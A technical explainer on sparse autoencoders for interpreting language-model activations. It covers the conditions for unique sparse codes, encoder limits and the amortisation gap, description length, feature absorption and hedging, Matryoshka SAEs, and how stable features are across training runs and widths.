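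In $d$ dimensions any $d + 1$ directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most $d + 1$, and directions drawn at random reach that maximum. With 4,096 dimensions, $x$ would then determine any code with up to 2,048 non-zero entries. That limit is much too optimistic for real activations, because an SAE reconstructs them only approximately. Two directions one degree apart are independent, so they needn't lower the spark, but replacing one with the other at strength 1 changes the vector by less than 0.02, and an SAE's reconstruction error is usually far larger than that.

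### Restricted isometry

A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, deals with near-collisions. It requires that $D$ roughly preserve the length of every sparse code. Formally, $D$ has the property of order $s$ if there is a constant $\delta_s$ below 1 such that

$$(1 - \delta_s)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\le\; (1 + \delta_s)\,\|z\|^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries. The useful order is $2K$, because the difference between two codes with $K$ non-zero entries can have $2K$ of them. If two such codes are a distance $r$ apart, their activation vectors are at least $r\sqrt{1 - \delta_{2K}}$ apart. Different codes then give different vectors, and a small error in the vector can't hide a large difference between codes.

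In the plane, $\delta_2$ is one half. The codes $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$ both have squared length 2, but they produce vectors of squared length 1 and 3, respectively. At order 3 the property fails, because $(1, 1, 1)$ produces the zero vector. Like the spark, restricted isometry therefore guarantees unique codes for $K = 1$, and it doesn't take non-negativity into account.

### How many dimensions a code needs

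The spark is usually intractable to compute, and certifying restricted isometry for a given matrix is no easier. Directions drawn at random, however, have the property with high probability if

$$d \;\ge\; C\,K \ln\frac{m}{K}$$

for some constant $C$. The logarithm comes from counting. Every small set of directions has to behave well, and the logarithm of the number of ways to choose $K$ directions out of $m$ grows roughly as $K \ln(m/K)$.

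For $m = 65{,}536$ and $K = 121$, the formula gives about 760 dimensions before multiplying by the constant. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for a constant of up to about five. In synthetic tests over a range of sizes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recovery began at a constant of about two, or roughly 1,500 dimensions for this example.

Reading every feature with one fixed linear map takes far more dimensions than sparse recovery. If $K$ features are active and each overlaps the one being read by up to $\mu$, the interference can add up to $K\mu$. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap in a heavily overcomplete dictionary is at least about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so this argument guarantees a small error only when $d$ is well above $K^2$. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 theorem by Garg and colleagues showing that the required dimension grows nearly quadratically with $K$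 for every linear method, including ones that don't rely on small overlaps. For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues give about 920 dimensions for sparse recovery and about 20,000 for linear readout. Both figures leave out constants, and the theorem behind the larger one assumes that $K$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of features, so neither is a precise threshold.

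An SAE encoder, a linear map followed by a cut-off, belongs to neither class. Shi and colleagues give no general width for it because its success depends on the inputs.

A trained dictionary isn't random either. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) checked how close trained SAEs came to conditions of this type, using SAEs whose dictionary directions had only a few non-zero entries each, which makes a related guarantee easier to estimate. All of them reconstructed activations successfully but missed the conditions by a wide margin. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the codes may still be unique. The figure of 760 shows that 4,096 dimensions have room for unique codes of this size, but not that a particular SAE's codes are unique.

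### Finding the sparsest code

Even when $x$ determines its code, finding the code can be hard. Trying every set of 121 directions out of 65,536 would take more than $10^{381}$ tests. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a practical amount of time.

Basis pursuit efficiently finds the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reconstruct $x$ exactly. If the dictionary satisfies a strong enough restricted isometry condition, that code is also the sparsest. A related method, FISTA, allows some reconstruction error. It repeatedly adjusts the code to reduce the error and then shrinks the entries towards zero.

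Matching pursuit builds the code one direction at a time. The orthogonal version that Mendoza-Smith used goes as follows:

1. Start with the whole vector as the residual, the part still to explain.
2. Find the direction along which the residual extends furthest, and add it to the active set.
3. Recompute the weights of all active directions to fit $x$ as closely as possible.
4. Subtract the resulting reconstruction from $x$ to get a new residual, and return to step 2 until $K$ directions are active.

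The vector $x = v_1 + v_2$ in the plane has projections $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$ onto the three directions. If only positive projections count, $v_1$ and $v_2$ tie. Choosing $v_1$ gives it a weight of $\tfrac12$ and leaves a residual with projections $0$, $\tfrac34$ and $-\tfrac34$. The second step therefore adds $v_2$, and refitting both weights gives the correct code, $(1, 1, 0)$. Plain matching pursuit doesn't refit earlier weights, so it would reach $(\tfrac12, \tfrac34, 0)$ after two steps and $(\tfrac78, \tfrac34, 0)$ after three, approaching the correct code gradually.

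Matching pursuit is greedy, so it may first pick a direction almost midway between two active ones because that direction fits $x$ better than either of them. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), matching pursuit can still find the right directions in a dictionary with strong overlaps if the overlaps stay within small groups. That paper and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) build matching pursuit into the SAE's encoder, which runs a fixed number of steps $T$ and returns a code with at most $T$ active latents.

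### What a single pass can't do

An ordinary SAE doesn't re-encode the residual, so an encoder with rows $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ and no biases returns two equally active features at half strength. For $x = v_1 + v_2$, it gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ instead of $(1, 1, 0)$. It can also miss a feature completely. For $x = 4v_1 + v_2$, the pre-activations are $(3.5, -1, -2.5)$, so the second latent stays off.

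The abrupt change of slope along $v_1$ already ruled out a fix with other weights, but a second proof is more general. Suppose that some encoder with a ReLU is exact on all inputs with one or two active features, and let $w$ and $c$ be the encoder row and bias of its first latent. Whenever the first feature is present, the latent is active, so its value equals its pre-activation $w \cdot x + c$. Four inputs are enough for a contradiction:

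- $x = v_1$ requires $w \cdot v_1 + c = 1$, and $x = 2v_1$ requires $2\,w \cdot v_1 + c = 2$. Hence $w \cdot v_1 = 1$ and $c = 0$.
- $x = v_1 + v_2$ requires $w \cdot v_1 + w \cdot v_2 = 1$. Hence $w \cdot v_2 = 0$.
- $x = v_1 + v_3$ likewise requires $w \cdot v_3 = 0$.

Adding the three products gives $w \cdot (v_1 + v_2 + v_3) = 1$. But the three directions sum to zero, so the left side must be 0, and no such encoder exists.

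The proof uses only the fact that an active latent's value equals its pre-activation, so it also applies to JumpReLU and TopK. It extends to every overcomplete dictionary as well. For exact recovery, each encoder row would need a dot product of 1 with its own direction and 0 with all the others, so $WD$ would be the identity matrix of size $m$. That matrix has rank $m$, but $WD$ has rank at most $d$ because $W$ has only $d$ columns. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves the general result with a similar rank argument.

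The encoder can also get wrong which features are active, not only their strengths. In the plane, the first feature is present over a sector of 240 degrees, everywhere except in the wedge between $v_2$ and $v_3$. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a straight line, and no half-plane matches a 240-degree sector, so the latent must be on for some inputs where the feature is absent or off for some where it is present. TopK with $k = 2$ does better because it compares the latents with each other. With encoder rows $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, it selects the right pair for every input with two active features, but it still gets their values wrong.

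The missing step is what statisticians call explaining away. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, illustrate it with wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof is evidence of rain, so it makes the sprinkler less likely even though the grass looks the same. In the plane, $v_1 + v_2$ and $\tfrac12 v_1$ both have projection $\tfrac12$ onto $v_1$, but the first feature's strength is 1 in the first case and $\tfrac12$ in the second. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the second feature is present. For noisy data with on-off features, Vafaii and colleagues prove that if a feature's direction overlaps another without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum of $x$ gives the right probability, for every $x$, that the feature is present.

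### How large is the gap?

An SAE amortises the search for a sparse code by training a fast encoder once and then using it on every input. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss in quality compared with the best sparse code for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

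The impossibility proof concerns exact recovery of every code, so it doesn't show how far an SAE's encoder falls short on typical inputs. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier theorems guarantee that one-pass encoders succeed on most random codes if they start close to the true dictionary. They measured the SAE's shortfall on synthetic data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. With the true dictionary supplied, an encoder with an extra hidden layer produced feature strengths whose correlation with the true ones was nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE's, and a separate search for each input did best. The SAE's disadvantage against the larger encoders was slightly greater with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

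Nobody knows the true code for a language model's activations, so researchers mostly compare reconstructions. Mendoza-Smith froze the dictionary of an ordinary SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M, and let each encoding method use 64 latents. The SAE encoder's reconstruction error averaged 34.3 percent of the activation vector's length. Orthogonal matching pursuit lowered the average to 27.0 percent, but even an optimised version ran more than 10,000 times slower than the encoder.

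Another of Mendoza-Smith's tests suggests that most of this kind of gain comes from choosing better latents. In an SAE whose directions each had seven non-zero entries, choosing all 64 latents at once and recomputing their strengths reduced the error from 57.0 to 54.6 percent, while choosing them one at a time reduced it to 45.8 percent.

A better search can improve the reconstruction without finding the right features, and it is mainly useful when the dictionary is already good. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data by withholding certain combinations of features during training. The task was to tell from the code whether a given feature was strong. FISTA with the true dictionary was about 97 percent accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features. SAEs did worse, and more training data didn't close the gap. Running FISTA on the SAE's own dictionary barely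 helped, because many of its directions were wrong. O'Neill and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When the methods had to learn the dictionary as well, a search on the SAE's dictionary matched the true feature strengths about as well as the SAE's encoder did.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger encoder might find features the language model doesn't use. On GPT-2 small, an encoder with one hidden layer reconstructed slightly better than an ordinary SAE with fewer active latents (31 against 36). Its latents were also easier to interpret: when a language model used written descriptions of the latents to predict where they would be active, its median score was 0.83 out of 1, against about 0.6 for the SAE's latents. This is evidence against the idea that stronger encoders produce less interpretable latents, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses those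 features. Latents from a full iterative search also scored only about 0.6, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to poor training.

Iterative methods have had mixed results on language models, as Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge. Their own method, BeFOND, beat every SAE they tested on two benchmarks for Gemma 2 2B. On one of these benchmarks, BeFOND at a width of 524,000 matched Google's published SAEs after about 6 million training tokens, compared with Google's 8 billion. BeFOND also learns its dictionary differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search. Vafaii and colleagues could switch off the corrections between overlapping latents on synthetic data, and they found that the corrections mattered more as the overlap increased.

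## Why might sparse features be easier to interpret?

A better search for the code doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. In the tests in *Tree SAE* (2026), an SAE with matching pursuit in its encoder reconstructed activations best of all the designs compared, but its latents were the least interpretable. SAE training doesn't aim at interpretability directly, because people's judgements are slow to collect and give training no slope to follow. Researchers use sparsity as a stand-in, for four separate reasons:

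- A latent that is active on few inputs has fewer cases to describe.
- An input with few active latents has a short explanation.
- Sparsity singles out one set of axes where dense methods allow many.
- If only a few of the world's many properties are present at a time, a sparse code may match how the data arose.

### Fewer cases to describe

If a latent is active on half of all tokens, its description has to fit half of all text. Rarer latents can be much easier to describe. One latent that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens were in that script, but they made up 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active. "Arabic script" is an accurate description of the latent's strong activations but a poor one of its weakest. Arabic tokens made up 98 percent of the tokens on which the latent's value was above 5, and 25 percent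 of those on which it was barely active.

A sparse latent is active on few tokens, but those tokens don't necessarily have anything in common. A latent active on 0.1 percent of a million tokens is active on 1,000 of them, and most sets of 1,000 tokens have no description much shorter than a list. Bricken and colleagues trained language models with only one neuron active at a time, which is as sparse as a layer can be, and individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. SAEs may not have this problem, because they are trained on squared error rather than next-token prediction.

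### Short explanations, measured in bits

One way to explain an activation vector is to name its active latents and give their strengths. The length of this explanation in bits is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to convey it. For 121 active latents out of 65,536, naming the latents takes

$$\log_2 \binom{65{,}536}{121} \approx 1{,}270 \text{ bits}$$

The strengths add 847 bits at 7 bits each, for a total of about 2,100 bits. The 4,096 numbers in an activation vector of Llama 3.1 8B would take 28,672 bits at the same precision. This comparison somewhat overstates the SAE's advantage, because its reconstruction loses part of the vector.

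Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing SAEs by this kind of measure. Their principle is minimum description length: among the codes that reconstruct the activations equally well, prefer the one that takes the fewest bits. They use a simple upper bound,

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

where $B$ is the number of bits per strength. It gives 2,783 bits for the example above, because it also pays for the order in which the latents are listed. For a GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000, it gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activation vector. That SAE explained 93 percent of the variance.

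The formula shows why the sparsest code needn't be the shortest. Reducing L0 without losing accuracy usually requires a wider dictionary, and every active latent then takes more bits to name. At the extreme of a single active latent, with one direction for every possible text of 128 tokens, naming the latent takes about 2,000 bits, more than the GPT-2 SAE needs for 65. (The paper prints 13,993 bits, apparently from multiplying by the 7 bits for the strength instead of adding them.)

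However, this result depends on listing every possible text. A dictionary that memorised the 8 billion activation vectors in Bricken and colleagues' training set would need only 33 bits to identify each one. To rule out such a dictionary, the measure has to include the bits needed to send the dictionary, or the code has to work on new text. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the dictionary in their definition but then ignore it, because any fixed number of bits becomes negligible with enough data. This reasoning doesn't apply to a memorised dictionary, which grows with the data.

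Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs of different widths with the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits. Very wide, very sparse ones learned patterns that resembled whole digits from the data set. The SAE with the shortest description fell in between, and its latents looked like pen strokes that many digits could share. Bricken and colleagues tried a similar measure on a language model, but the total information in the code and the remaining error didn't generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Runs with an L0 in the hundreds and a low error could score better than sparser runs with a higher error. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid such comparisons by holding the error fixed.

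A short list of latents is also useful only if each one makes sense by itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this requirement independent additivity. If a latent's meaning depended on which others were active, a reader would have to consider 7,260 pairs for 121 latents. A linear decoder meets the requirement in one sense, since each latent adds its own direction whatever else is active. But the language model's later layers are nonlinear, so the effect of that direction on the output can still depend on the other latents.

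### Axes that can't rotate freely

Suppose a method describes data with two perpendicular directions and places no restriction on the weights. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees and adjusting the weights to match gives the same reconstructions. The data therefore provide no reason to interpret one pair of directions rather than the other.

*From Approximation to Emergence* explains that sparse data provide a reason to prefer one set of directions over a rotated set. If most inputs use one direction at a time, their weights look like $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. After a 45-degree rotation, they look like $(0.71, 0.71)$ or $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The rotation doubles the number of non-zero weights and raises the sum of their absolute values from 1 to 1.41, so a sparsity penalty favours the original directions.

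*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) demonstrates this on synthetic data generated from four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. The features occurred independently, one on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features. Principal component analysis couldn't have separated the three rarer ones, because they have equal variance, so any rotation among them fits equally well.

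The penalty selects the sparsest axes, which match the features here because the features occur independently. When features tend to occur together, the sparsest axes can differ from them.

### Is the world sparse?

Bricken and colleagues cite a long-standing hypothesis that many of the hidden variables behind natural data are sparse. For example, a typical sentence isn't in Arabic script, doesn't contain a DNA sequence and doesn't mention most of the people a language model knows about. The few features researchers had identified in language models also appeared very sparse. Ayonrinde and colleagues suspect that this sparsity is why SAEs compress activations well.

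Other properties are common. Every word has a first letter and a part of speech, so a complete account of a token includes common properties as well as rare ones. Properties also depend on each other. For example, every bird is an animal, and the word "short" starts with S.

Minimising L0 and minimising description length can lead to different codes for such hierarchies. Suppose 10 percent of inputs mention an animal, and half of those animals are birds. With one latent for birds and another for all other animals, the average L0 is 0.10. With one latent for animals and a second for birds, it is 0.15. Minimising L0 therefore selects the first code, which has no latent for animals in general. The second code has a slightly shorter description length (0.569 bits per input, compared with 0.573) because the bird latent only needs to be sent when the animal latent is on.

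### Feature absorption

Hierarchies can also leave a general latent that fails to activate on some inputs where its feature is present. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors, with $f_1$ the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for the word "short". The activation vector for "short" is $f_1 + f_2$. The natural code has two active latents, one for each direction.

An SAE can reconstruct the vector for "short" with only one active latent. Let the "short" latent have direction $f_1 + f_2$, and let the "starts with S" latent have encoder row $f_1 - f_2$. On "short", the "starts with S" latent has pre-activation $1 - 1 = 0$, so it is off, and the "short" latent reconstructs the whole vector. On other words that start with S, the "starts with S" latent activates as before. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the "short" latent has absorbed the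 "starts with S" direction.

They prove that training favours it. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect throughout, and the average sum of the two latents is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{alone}}$$

where $p_{\text{both}}$ is the share of inputs with both features and $p_{\text{alone}}$ the share with only the general one. The sum falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. The proof lets the absorbing direction grow longer than one. If directions have to keep length one, full absorption lowers the sum on "short" from 2 to $\sqrt2$ instead of to 1, so it still pays.

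Chanin and colleagues changed the four-feature experiment so that one of the rare features occurred only when the common one was present. The SAE showed absorption, as the proof predicts, and still recovered the two independent features perfectly. When the rare feature occurred without the common one 5 percent of the time, absorption was partial, and the common feature's latent had a value of 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features. A BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption, although it has no sparsity penalty, because a latent not used for one feature is available for another.

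To look for absorption in a real language model, they used Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with widths of 16,000 and 65,000. The first letter of a word made a convenient test because the right answer is always known. The experiment went as follows:

1. Prompt the model with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete, and record the activation vector at that word.
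2. Train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to read the first letter from these vectors.
3. Find the latent whose encoder row is closest to the probe's direction for each letter.
4. Look for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which that latent is off.
5. Switch off the other active latents one at a time, and measure how far the model's score for the correct letter falls relative to the other letters.

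In one SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appeared to detect "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's only about a fifth as much as latent 6510's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off hurt the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

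Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own for two other language models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is conservative because it ignores cases where the general latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed direction. However, spelling is only one kind of hierarchy, and an unusually clear-cut one. The test also works only up to layer 17, after which the model has moved the information about the letter to another token.

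Bricken and colleagues had seen similar gaps in 2023. Their Arabic latent didn't activate on five examples of the prefix "al-", and a different Arabic latent was active on exactly those examples. Such gaps are a problem for anyone using a latent as a detector. A latent that seems to track deception, for example, could miss an arbitrary set of cases, and a list of its strongest activations wouldn't include them.

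Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a general direction replaces the specific ones. In their model, $k$ specific features are present at once, and the direction of each is the general direction plus its own part of length $\alpha$. Coding them separately costs $\lambda k$ in sparsity penalty. Using only the general direction costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

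$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the threshold is 2. With $k = 1$, there is no threshold, and the specific direction is always the better choice. The $k = 1$ case applies to "short" because a token is only ever one word. TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

### Composed features

Sparsity can also produce a latent for a combination of features with no hierarchy between them. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with 100 latents, including one for "red triangle", needs only one active at a time, so its L0 is half as large. The explanation is no shorter, because picking one of 100 takes 6.6 bits, the same as picking one of ten twice. The dictionary is five times as long and has no latent for a combination missing from the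 training data.

A latent for a combination of features can be worthwhile if the combination is common enough. Suppose two features are each present on 10 percent of inputs, and the code describes each latent separately. If the features are independent, they occur together on 1 percent of inputs. By Ayonrinde and colleagues' formulas, a third latent for the combination then reduces the average L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the description from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. The third latent reduces L0 however rarely the features occur together, but it shortens the description only if they do so on more than about 2.5 percent of inputs.

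Researchers can look for composed features by training a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. Chanin and colleagues mention an earlier study that used this method to break a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The Einstein latent may not be a mistake, because a language model may well represent both the man and his properties. But the parts show that the latent's direction contains general information that the code doesn't list separately.

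### Matryoshka SAEs

A wider SAE has more room for absorbed and composed features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives an example from a model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent.

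Their solution is named after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries, each made up of the first $m_j$ latents of the full one, and each has to reconstruct the activation vector without help from later latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \|x - \hat{x}_j\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ latents. The full loss also has the usual term for dead latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "starts with S" but not "short". If the general latent is off on "short", the smallest dictionary's squared error is 2, while keeping the latent on reduces it to 1. Absorption therefore increases the smallest dictionary's error, so general latents tend to stay active on all the inputs they describe. Later latents can represent more specific features.

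Bussmann and colleagues trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with five nested dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, they compared as follows with BatchTopK SAEs of the same width:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

In another comparison, a second SAE was trained on the dictionary directions of each SAE. It explained 42 percent of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's directions and 55 percent in the BatchTopK SAE's, which suggests that the Matryoshka SAE had fewer composed features. Switching off the Matryoshka SAE's latents for one concept also did less damage to other concepts. Its interpretability scores were about the same, and it took about 50 percent longer to train. In a small model trained on chess, where researchers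 can tell from the board which features to look for, Matryoshka SAEs found no more of those features than other designs did. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs nevertheless use a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features*.

The nested dictionaries bring a problem of their own, because the smallest ones are too narrow to give every feature a latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that a narrow SAE mixes correlated features together. In their simplest example, a general feature is present on 25 percent of inputs, a specific one accompanies it a fifth of the time, and the SAE has one latent. If the latent's direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the general feature, the smallest squared error comes from maximising

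$$0.2\cos^2\theta + 0.05\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

The solution is $\tan 2\theta = \tfrac12$, which makes $\theta$ about 13 degrees. The best direction therefore contains 0.24 parts of the specific feature for each part of the general one, and the trained SAE's direction contained about a quarter. A higher sparsity penalty doesn't reduce this mixing, because the specific feature never occurs without the general one and so never causes an extra activation. On Gemma 2 2B, the mixing was worst in narrow SAEs but still measurable at a width of 65,536.

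Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder row, while hedging adds it. The two can partly cancel, and the 2025 study balances them by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one outperformed both a standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on three of the benchmarks, and absorption stayed low. But one set of weights can't always cancel both effects for every feature.

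The newer *Tree SAE* trains latents in an explicit hierarchy and reconstructs activations considerably better than Matryoshka SAEs, with similar interpretability scores. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead disrupts the patterns in the text that make features appear together, which consistently reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

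## Do different autoencoders find the same features?

If latents correspond to features that a language model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same latents. The order of latents is arbitrary, so researchers match them by direction. Two latents usually count as a match if the cosine of the angle between their dictionary directions is at least 0.7. Unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so matches rarely occur by chance. The threshold is still loose, because it allows angles of up to about 45 degrees.

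### Same data, different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose then matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 percent of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

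The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were hard to interpret, but some were interpretable, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, yet its similarity to its assigned partner in another SAE was only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

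Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between SAEs fell as they got wider or used more active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 reported that more than 90 percent of latents were shared.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how the number of active latents, $k$, affects stability in SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, where $d$ is 512. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and three seeds for each value of $k$, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other SAEs. After a billion tokens, 64 percent of latents were stable at $k = 64$, 56 percent at $k = 128$ and 3.4 percent at $k = 256$. At $k = 256$, the number of active latents is half the number of dimensions, so the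 code is hardly sparse. Nearly 80 percent of the latents at this setting were active on fewer than 100 of 1.31 million test tokens, but only about 16 percent of the rest were stable.

More training data makes the learned dictionary more consistent, but reconstruction improves much faster. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million, when reconstruction was already almost as good as the reference's. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the dictionaries would converge with enough data if training always approached the best possible solution and all the best solutions had the same directions. Nobody has established either condition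 for real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to a failure of the first condition, because the loss has many local optima and the seed affects which one training reaches.

### Which latents reappear?

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, but few latents were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The 75 percent isn't directly comparable with the 42 percent for Pythia-160M, because the language model and the place in the network were different, the SAEs were narrower, and the encoder rows didn't have to match.

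Unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5 percent of runs, mattered less to the reconstruction. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable latents. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but this still degraded the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much less than switching off the stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to track spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9 percent of their automatic descriptions and 11.3 percent of those for stable latents.

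Unstable latents still have some structure. Their directions were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space, with an effective dimension of about 60 percent of $d$, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones. The unstable latents of different SAEs also spanned much the same subspace, so different runs apparently learn different axes for it. In a test on synthetic data, SAEs recovered the subspace spanned by a group of true features but not the individual features. Sparsity is supposed to determine a single set of axes, but it seems not to in these subspaces.

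A latent's stability is fairly predictable from a single run. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six simple statistics, such as how often and how strongly a latent is active. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it ranked the stable one higher 87 percent of the time. Frequency alone gave 61 percent. The best single predictor, at 82 percent, was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded directions recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so they weren't matched just because their directions happened to be close.

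### Splitting as width grows

SAEs of different widths differ more systematically. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared eight GPT-2 SAEs with widths from 768 to 98,304. About 65 percent of the latents in a wider SAE either resembled a latent in the narrower one or were a more specific version of it, and the other 35 percent were new.

They checked this division by adding latents from the SAE of width 1,536 to the one of width 768, one at a time. Of the 657 latents without a match, 628 reduced the reconstruction error. One of these responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to it. Of the 879 latents with a match, 598 increased the error, because the smaller SAE already represented most of what they added. A wider SAE therefore uses some of its extra latents to represent new information and others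 to represent what the smaller SAE already captured, but with fewer active latents.

The second use produces feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. In a reply under the post, the researchers describe a latent for weekdays in the narrowest SAE. At a width of 49,152, individual days had their own latents, and the average of their directions was close to the direction of the original weekday latent. Someone who looks only at the wider SAE might wrongly conclude that the language model has no general representation of weekdays, and absorption creates the same false impression.

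### Too few or too many active latents

A badly chosen L0 can also cause splitting. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example with the features pet, cat and dog. A text about a cat has the vector $a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{cat}}$, and a text about a dog has $a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{dog}}$. An SAE that may use only one latent per text must learn the two sums as its directions to reconstruct both vectors. Neither latent is then active on all pets, even if the SAE has room for a third. If the SAE has three latents and may use two per text, it can represent all three features separately.

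Peng and colleagues call such mixed directions molecules. They found one in an SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on the output of a Google model that represents each text as a single vector. The latent was active on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. An SAE with 131,072 latents had a separate latent for each of these topics. The wider SAE also had a higher $k$ (128 instead of 32), so the comparison doesn't show which change separated them.

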